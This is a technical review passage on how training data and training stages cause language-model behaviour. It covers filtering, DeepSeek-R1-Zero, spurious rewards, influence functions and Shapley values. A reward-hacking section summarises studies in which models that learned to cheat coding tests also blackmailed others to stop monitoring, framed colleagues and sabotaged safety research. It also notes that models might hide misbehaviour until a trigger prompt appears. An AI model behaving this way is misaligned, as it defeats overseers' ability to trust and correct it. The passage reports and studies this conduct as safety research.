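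Maiwald and colleagues are less optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues about how long the effect lasts. Further training on the removed virus families restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, and they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as durable. Ten thousand training steps are many more than earlier safeguards survived, but they are still cheap to run. The low cost matters less to the question of what caused the ability, because Maiwald and colleagues retrained the models on the same data they had removed, and the models could have learned viral proteins from it without having known them before.

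The speed of relearning is an imperfect guide to what a model doesn't know. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text and also trained the model to become worse at predicting it during pretraining. To match the unfiltered model's performance, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. The same medical text had been filtered out for both, so slow relearning can reflect active suppression as well as ignorance.

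*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a filtered model's internal activity may still encode relevant knowledge that its ordinary output doesn't show. Researchers can check for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations. But the information a probe finds may be quite crude. Probes on Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered models, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognise medicine as a subject despite having little knowledge of it.

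### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from many kinds of text. To test this, they compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt more easily made it behave badly.

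In Mackie's terms, a tendency may have many minimal sufficient sets, while an obscure fact has only a few. That would fit the results from the two studies of 6.9-billion-parameter models, in which filtering out biology text brought one test score down to chance, but filtering out AI text left a model that still made many misaligned choices. The scores aren't directly comparable. A model that knows none of the biology should score about 25%, so a score at chance suggests that the knowledge is missing. On a test with two actions, a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained without the AI text chose it 31% of the time, so it clearly preferred the aligned action and must have learned that preference from the remaining text.

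## Omitting or changing a training stage

The filtering studies changed the text a model learned from but kept the same sequence of training stages. Researchers can also omit a whole stage or change how it works. The results are harder to interpret because omitting a stage changes the starting point for every later one.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses the importance of order as

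U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π))

where π is a model and U_A and U_B are the updates that stages A and B make to it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so an earlier stage also changes the data that a later one works with. In the paper's experiments, models that had reached the same accuracy by different methods responded very differently to subsequent reinforcement learning.

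### An early stage and a late one

In an invented example, a model is trained in three stages. Midtraining includes worked sums in which the writer checks each answer, and the model picks up the habit. Fine-tuning then teaches it to be polite. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct sums, which would have taught the model to check its answers if it hadn't been doing so already. If a laboratory leaves out the worked sums, the finished model still checks its answers. This is a case of pre-emption, because midtraining produced the habit in the original run before reinforcement learning could.

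A later stage can also hide what an earlier one did. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model to give short answers without any working, and that reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits the model already shows now and then. The share of answers the model checks might be:

| Worked sums in midtraining | After midtraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
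| Included | 60% | 1% | 90% |
| Left out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference is one point after fine-tuning but 90 points after reinforcement learning, so a test run only after fine-tuning would make the worked sums look irrelevant.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a real case of hiding. The team midtrained a model on material about a charter of principles, then used reinforcement learning that favoured a rival choice. In a version without written reasoning, the model's choices differed from those of a control without the charter by only 8%. In a separate version that did reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it had seen only in midtraining, then made the rival choice anyway. (In Tice and colleagues' study, post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models without closing it.)

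Comparing several training sequences helps to separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences: fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by either of two further methods, and fine-tuning followed by both, in either order. All five begin with fine-tuning because the model can't be tested until it has learned to answer with an option number. Fine-tuning is therefore part of the causal field, so the comparison can't show what would happen without it.

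### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek left out fine-tuning when it trained R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right.

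The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt, rᵢ, with the rewards for the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage (A) more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt scores 1 and the other fifteen score 0, A is about +3.9 for the successful attempt and about −0.26 for each of the others. If all sixteen fail, A is 0 for every attempt, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally for this training to work.

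During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, an American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and reflective words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may be part of the reason.

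R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME after reinforcement learning with correct rewards was applied directly to the base model, without fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. The base model and reinforcement learning were therefore sufficient for a high score, and fine-tuning was not necessary. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning the base model would also be sufficient without reinforcement learning.

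DeepSeek's other model, R1, provides some evidence about that set. The team trained R1 by alternating the two methods and tested it after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after its first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

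Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 59.0%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to about the level R1-Zero reached without fine-tuning. On this test, the two stages look like partial substitutes. The comparison isn't clean, because R1's reinforcement learning also rewarded keeping to one language, and all of R1's training took 41,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. For following instructions, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning.

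DeepSeek omitted the fine-tuning stage, but its base model may already have been trained on similar text. The company did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data, but it found many web pages there with answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper says the base model had been trained on "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If so, pretraining had already taught the model some of what fine-tuning would have, and the same method might fail on a base model trained without such pages.

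Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, is another possible explanation. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared ten-word sequences with test material, but concedes that paraphrased questions could have remained. Such questions could have inflated the AIME score. Contamination is a less convincing explanation for R1-Zero's 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition that took place after the cutoff for the pretraining data.

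### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the reinforcement learning stage but changed what it rewarded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They report that accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded incorrect answers, and 21.4 when they gave rewards at random. Rewarding incorrect answers or rewarding at random often failed to improve two other families of models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

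The obvious candidate for a sufficient set of causes was reinforcement learning with correct rewards, perhaps with some ordinary background conditions. The Qwen result shows that correct rewards are not always necessary, and the failures on other models show that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough without something like Qwen's special features. Reinforcement learning with any reward, combined with those features, is therefore a second sufficient set, but researchers disagree about what the features are.

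Shao, Li and colleagues think random rewards happen to strengthen a useful habit. GRPO limits how far an update can move the probability of each token. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 or fall to 0.008. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so the limits leave a slight push towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's habit was to write code as part of its reasoning, without running it, which it did in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards.

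Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 from random and incorrect rewards are due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

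Some of the gain may also have come from learning the test format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only raised Qwen to the score it already got without a chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most under-reported how well the models did before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model when that was tested properly.

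*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, partly because its own training questions came from datasets that aren't among Qwen's listed sources. But Wu and colleagues' complaint is about the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

### When random rewards work

Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate any one cause, because the two models differ in many ways. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, instead compared saved copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

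Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points but random rewards added only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of this gain. Across twelve copies of the model from midtraining, the average change under random rewards varied widely, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

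A copy that starts out more accurate also writes better answers for random rewards to strengthen. To remove this difference, the team trained two copies, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of midtraining, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the pretrained copy wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points and the midtrained copy gained 4.5. When the midtrained copy wrote them, the pretrained copy gained 2.9 points and the midtrained copy gained 13.7. Midtraining therefore changed how the model learned as well as what it wrote.

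The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. For this model, a rough formula for a large gain is

E ↔ R ∧ ((C ∧ K) ∨ (M ∧ P))

where K is the knowledge the model has by late pretraining, M is the state it reaches at some points in midtraining, and P is a prompt that indicates the task. M and P are enough in only some runs. A broad mixture of prompts may even reverse the effect, since *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on such a mixture made a model's output more random and severely damaged its abilities.

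### Reward hacking and its framing

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit before the tests can run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to do this during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that the hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model.

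They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about ways to cheat. In one condition, they added a prompt with wording such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They trained a control group on a version of the problems without the loopholes. The misalignment score averages ten measures, including how often the model uses blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it frames a colleague for a crime.

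| Learned to hack? | Framing of the hacking | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Low |
| Yes | None | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Yes | Acceptable, in the training prompt | About the same as without hacking |
| Yes | Acceptable, in midtraining documents | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Three candidate causes of the wider misbehaviour are reinforcement learning on coding problems by itself, learning to hack by itself, and learning to hack without a training prompt that calls hacking acceptable. The control group rules out the first, and the models trained with the prompt rule out the second, which leaves the third for this base model. Learning to hack and the absence of the prompt are therefore both INUS conditions of the wider misbehaviour, meaning that each is an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is sufficient but not necessary to produce it.

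The last row shows that the framing's effect depends on the training stage at which it is introduced. Jose and Stastny midtrained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the models without any framing. The scores of the four runs with these documents don't overlap with those of the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 126.

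Their explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents failed to override this. When they used documents to create a new association between hacking and particular ethical stances, models that learned to hack did adopt those stances. If their explanation is right, the base model's existing association belongs in the sufficient set with H and not-A. Ablating the framing alone can't test that, because every model compared had the association.

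A more worrying possibility is that the prompt ties the wider misbehaviour to itself instead of preventing it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside ordinary use. A model trained this way could behave well in an ordinary test but misbehave when it saw the training prompt again, so researchers should test it both with and without that prompt. The prompt can also change which solutions the model tries during training, so its effect may not come only from how the model interprets them. The result may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

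### Varying several stages together

In these three cases, the outcome seems to depend on what the base model had learned before reinforcement learning. Testing this requires varying the earlier stages as well. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did so in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models of 100 million parameters and invented arithmetic problems with different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They varied how often simple problems from one rare setting appeared in pretraining, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, in which half the problems came from that setting.

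Reinforcement learning taught the models to solve problems in the rare setting only when they had also had a small amount of exposure to that setting in pretraining. No exposure or 0.1% was not enough, but with 1% the models learned to solve even 20-step problems, although they had seen only two-step problems in that setting during pretraining.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning doesn't always need prior exposure to a behaviour. Frequent and accurate rewards could teach a behaviour that the base model almost never produced, but rewards given only for a final success couldn't.

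Midtraining can supply what pretraining left out. *PRISM* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to several model families, with and without midtraining. Without midtraining, AIME scores stayed near zero for most of them. With both stages, the average over six tests rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. The paper attributes 14 to 18 points to midtraining and 8 to 12 to reinforcement learning, but it measured these gains one stage after the other, so they don't isolate each stage's contribution. If reinforcement learning achieves little without midtraining, some of its 8 to 12 points depend on midtraining too.

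R1-Zero seems to contradict this, since it did well on AIME after going straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's base model was very large and, according to its developers, had already been trained on a lot of written reasoning, so pretraining may have given it what midtraining gave *PRISM*'s models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Because the budget was fixed, omitting midtraining also meant doing more reinforcement learning, so this comparison measures the effect of replacing some reinforcement learning with midtraining. Using most of the budget for midtraining worked better on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better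 on much harder ones.

Omitting a stage usually removes its data too. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) separates the two effects by either giving the same 200,000 puzzles their own midtraining stage or mixing them into pretraining or reinforcement learning. If a model does equally well either way, it needed the puzzles but not the separate stage.

### The same training on different models

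Whether a stage matters also depends on the model that receives it. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, gave seven models from three families the same further training, with the same settings, and measured how their general abilities and habits changed. All seven had already been through post-training by their developers. The table shows some average changes after fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general examples, relative to each original model:

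| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as bullet points | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Testing this fine-tuning on only one model could mislead, because it hardly affected the length of Qwen's answers but changed the length of Gemma's considerably. Qwen isn't simply harder to change, since its ability to work in several languages suffered, as did Llama's, while Gemma's was largely unaffected.

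These averages differ in size but not in direction. Wu and colleagues, however, found that random rewards had opposite effects, raising Qwen's score on MATH-500 and eventually lowering Llama's.

Thede and colleagues also found that a later stage could reverse an earlier loss. After fine-tuning, Llama's answers covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than the original model's. After a further stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, they covered 4.8% more. Someone who tested only the finished model would miss the loss from fine-tuning.

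Using the same settings for every model is fair in one sense, but the same learning rate may change some models more than others. Some of the differences between families could therefore come from how much the training changed each model, rather than from what the model had learned before. Repeating the training at several learning rates, and comparing models that had improved equally on legal tasks, would help to separate these two causes.

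## Estimating which training data mattered: data attribution

The filtering and stage experiments tested causes that researchers had picked in advance. Data attribution instead starts from a trained model's behaviour and estimates how much each training example or group of examples contributed to it.

The most direct method is to train the model again without the example. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is

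f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data)

where f is the quantity of interest, such as the model's error on a test question. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, treat this as an ideal that is out of reach for large models, because every example needs its own training run.

Retraining once without each example wouldn't be enough, because chance differences between runs can easily hide the effect of a single example. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a similar test on a small network trained on data about concrete. The results varied so much between runs that they looked almost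 the same whichever example was missing. The averages over many runs differed slightly, so the effects were real but very small.

### From removing an example to reweighting it

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Suppose z has a weight of 1 + ε in training, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = −1 removes z. If training has reached the lowest possible error, the pushes that all the examples exert on the parameters cancel out. A small change in z's weight upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until they reach a new one. The calculation finds how fast they shift as ε moves away from 0, assumes that they continue at the same rate all the way to −1, and converts the total shift into a change in the model's output:

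leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/N) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- N is the number of training examples.
- L(z) is the model's loss, or error, on z. Its gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes.
- ∇f(q) is the same kind of list for the measured output on a test question q. The ᵀ means that the two lists combine into a single number.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into a shift, which is larger where the loss is flatter.

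This works well for simple models such as logistic regression, but often poorly for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch to three causes. A neural network has many equally good solutions, so a network retrained from scratch may end up far from the original, but the formula only describes nearby solutions. H often has no inverse, and the usual remedy, adding a constant to its diagonal, also penalises any movement away from the original parameters. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so if it continues without z, much of the change comes from the extra training.

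The formula does predict well what happens when z is removed while the trained model's predictions are kept close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets influence functions this way for language models. The formula therefore describes how a particular trained model would respond to slightly less of z, whereas retraining shows what the model would have become without it. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to choose sentences that helped with grammar, then checked their choice by retraining.

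The formula also does not account for the order of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues point out that it treats the finished model as the best fit to the data from every stage at once, which is false if fine-tuning has overwritten some of what the model learned in pretraining.

Redundancy makes the difference between reweighting and removal much larger. In an invented example, two identical documents teach a fact, and the model's score on it is 1 − e^(−3(w₁ + w₂)), where w₁ and w₂ are the documents' weights. With both at full weight, the score is 0.998. The predicted and actual losses are:

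| Removal | Drop predicted from a small reweighting | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Both documents | 0.015 | 0.998 |

The prediction for one document is too low, but the predicted and actual values are both small. The prediction for the pair is wrong by a factor of 67, because near full weight, changing the weight of either document barely changes the score.

### Fitting scores to many retrained models

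Another approach is to retrain on random subsets and look for a pattern. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs. For each test photograph, they fitted a formula that predicts the result from the list of training images included:

g(S) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every image i in the subset S

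The predicted result was the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. For classifiers trained on new random halves of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This approach was practical because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, but it would not be feasible with a large language model.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They also predict each model's result by adding up the method's scores for the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, so 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

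Adding up scores assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. Datamodels assume this openly, and influence functions do so implicitly by extending a straight line. For margins on CIFAR-10 the assumption worked remarkably well, but it fails for two duplicates that are each sufficient for a behaviour. If the result is 1 when at least one duplicate is present and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit gives each a score of 1/2:

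| Duplicates present | Actual result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| Either one alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

This fit predicts that removing one duplicate will cause a half-point drop, when it causes none. Yet the rank correlation over the four combinations is 0.82, which would usually count as a good LDS.

The size of the subsets matters too. If researchers leave out a random half of the data, both duplicates are missing in about a quarter of the runs. If they leave out 1%, both are missing in about one run in 10,000. A high LDS on such small removals is therefore almost no evidence about what would happen if both duplicates were removed.

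### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with redundancy by averaging a source's effect over many combinations of the other sources. If the sources are added one at a time, a source's Shapley value is the change in the result when it is added, averaged over every possible order. *Data Shapley* (2019) recommends it as a fairer measure of value than the leave-one-out effect, partly because it gives equal values to two sources that make the same difference to every subset of the others.

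If two training examples are duplicates, whichever is added first produces the whole behaviour and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Both leave-one-out effects are zero because the behaviour remains when either one is removed. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leaving out an example removes only the information unique to it, while anything it shares with other examples stays in the data.

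In the invented chess example, E ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where A is the rulebooks, B the game records and C the full course. As the earlier table of eight mixes showed, every leave-one-out effect from the full mix is again zero. The Shapley values come from six orders:

| Order of adding | Source that produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
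| C, B, A | C |

The values are 1/6 for the rulebooks, 1/6 for the game records and 2/3 for the course. They add up to 1, which is the difference between having all the sources and having none.

The rulebooks' Shapley value of 1/6 means that they complete a minimal sufficient set in one order out of six. It doesn't mean that removing them would reduce the behaviour by a sixth, or that a sixth of the model's skill came from them. As long as adding data never blocks the behaviour, a source has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. If it belongs to one, it completes that set in at least one order, where the rest of the set comes first. If it belongs to none, it has nothing to complete in any order. A positive value therefore shows that a source is at least an INUS condition, though the behaviour may survive without it. A value of zero shows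 that the source is irrelevant in every combination, which a leave-one-out effect of zero cannot show.

Both inferences can fail when some data can suppress the behaviour. In the version of the example where the rulebooks interfere with the course, E ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ not-A). Adding the rulebooks creates the behaviour if only the game records are present, and removes it if only the course is. These two effects cancel, so the rulebooks' Shapley value is exactly zero even though they change whether the behaviour occurs in both cases.

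Shapley values also depend on how many substitutes a source has. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers a data seller who copies someone else's dataset and adds the copy to the original. The copy contains nothing new but receives half of the total value. Critics of Shapley values may be right that this is an unfair way to divide payments, and it misleads people who want to know which data they can delete.

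*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) illustrates this with eight training points in clusters of three, two, two and one. A model handles a cluster correctly if it has seen at least one point from it. If each cluster is worth 1, a point's Shapley value is 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on the size of its cluster. Someone who deletes the lowest values first will delete all three points of the largest cluster, and after the third deletion the model can no longer handle that cluster. In a better order, they could delete four points without harm, leaving one in each cluster. The value of 1/3 was correct for the full dataset, but once the other two points in the cluster are gone, the last one is worth 1.

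### The smallest removal that changes a prediction

When no single removal eliminates a behaviour, researchers can look for the smallest group of examples whose removal does. Ilyas and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2022, defining a test image's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes newly trained classifiers misclassify that image on average.

Trying every set was impossible, so they used the datamodel to guide the search. For a given test image, they removed the 10 training images with the highest scores, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retraining several classifiers each time. From these results they estimated how many images they needed to remove, and added 20% to be safe. The estimate was 250 training images or fewer (0.5% of the training set) for about half of the 300 test images, and under 40 for a fifth of them.

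These sets came from an additive formula, so the team had to check them by retraining without each one. The retrained classifiers got the test image wrong in over 90% of cases, compared with about 60% for the best sets the team could find with other attribution methods. A successful check shows that removing the set is enough to change the prediction, but a smaller set might also work, and some of the removed images may have been irrelevant.

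Two years later, Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, examined the effect of removing single training sources from image generators. They trained 23 ensembles, most with 22 networks, and each network saw about half of the training sources. To remove a source, they switched off the networks that had seen it and generated the same image again with the rest. They defined an image's counterfactual radius as the largest change that removing any single source could make to it.

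The radius shrank as the training sets grew. In a generator of black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 images had a radius of zero, meaning that removing any single source left every pixel unchanged. Dai and Gifford call such images unattributable, and suggest that they might escape copyright rules because producing them required no access to any particular source. But a radius of zero shows only that the generator could have produced the image without any one of its sources. An image that depended on two duplicate sources would also have a radius of zero, even though removing both could change it completely. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they did not study the effect of removing several sources together.

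### Redundancy in newer methods

Attribution methods also have more trouble finding the relevant documents when many of them state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, varied how many documents stated each one, and measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

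The benchmark tests whether a method can find the documents that could have taught the fact, so a method that does poorly on it may still estimate leave-one-out effects accurately. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may well change almost nothing, and a score near zero would then be correct.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the way methods calculate gradients. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

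gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the odds are p / (1 − p). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the other. A document that taught the model a fact can therefore get a tiny score because the model has learned the fact so well. The standard methods also average over every token, although only a few of the tokens state the fact. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

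They then tested removal directly on an existing collection of real facts. When they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 8% if the ranking used the usual scores and by 40% if it used log-odds. The documents chosen with log-odds evidently mattered much more as a group, even if no single one did.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole subsets of the training data instead of adding up separate scores. They use a statistical model, built from the network's gradients, to estimate the uncertainty about each answer. Information loss, a graded counterpart of necessity, is how much this uncertainty would rise if a subset were missing from the full data. Information gain, a graded counterpart of sufficiency, is how much it would fall if the subset were the only data available.

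To see how this treats duplicates, suppose that the uncertainty about an answer starts with a variance of 1, and that each of two equivalent examples measures the answer with a noise variance of 0.1. The variance falls to 1/11 with one example and 1/21 with both. Information is half the natural logarithm of the ratio between two variances, which gives:

| Subset | Information gain | Information loss |
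|---|---|---|
| One example | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| Both examples | 1.52 | 1.52 |

One of the two examples provides most of the information on its own, but removing it does little harm if the other remains. Once a search has selected one, adding the other gains only 0.32, so the search will tend to choose something different.

Tailor and colleagues prove that the two measures agree when the assumed noise is very high. But in that limit both reduce to a sum of separate scores, so they again count duplicates twice. The measures are most useful for studying redundancy when they disagree.

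Their experiments fit this reading. Classifiers trained on only 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3% accuracy with images selected by information gain, 30.8% with randomly selected images, and 15.7% with images selected by TRAK. Much of TRAK's disadvantage came from selecting too many images of some classes. Information loss did much worse than information gain, as one would expect from a measure of which images are hard to replace. Information loss did better at finding images planted to make a classifier give wrong answers, recovering all of them in the team's test. But neither measure shows whether an example made the right answer more or less likely, only how much it reduced the uncertainty.

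### Training data for an arithmetic skill

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) measured how the effects of training data changed while a model was learning a skill, whereas most attribution studies examine a finished model. They trained a 152-million-parameter model from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single-step facts, verbal procedures and computer code. They tested it on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The model solved all of them by a third of the way through training.

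They used MAGIC, which calculates an influence function by working backwards through every update of a training run. It doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, but it still estimates the effect of removing data by extrapolating linearly from a small change in the data's weight. Over a full run of a smaller model, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store. When they capped these numbers, the LDS was about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance.

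It worked much better over short periods. The team took four saved copies of the larger model and trained each for another 100 steps on new text, divided into blocks of 512 tokens. They repeated this 48 times per copy, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The typical effect in this table is the standard deviation of the change in loss across the 48 removals:

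| Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Loss on test problems | Typical effect of a removal | Effect as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.342 | 0.000266 | 0.08% |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.101 | 0.000227 | 0.22% |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.0067 | 0.0000767 | 1.1% |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 1.1% |

The scores closely tracked the effects of retraining, but only for the run they came from. When the team kept the same blocks but changed the batch size or optimiser in a smaller model, the rankings of individual blocks had almost nothing in common. Patterns across the four formats did carry over between runs.

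Between the first window and the last, the typical effect of a removal shrank 44-fold, but the loss itself fell about 600-fold, so each removal changed a larger share of the remaining loss. The smaller raw effect therefore doesn't show that the data stopped mattering once the model had the skill. If we treat the average loss as coming from a single token, the typical shift in the log-odds of the right answer also grew about twelvefold, from about 0.0009 in the first window to 0.011 in the last. All four windows used the same number of steps and the same learning rate, so smaller updates late in training can't explain the decline in the raw effects.

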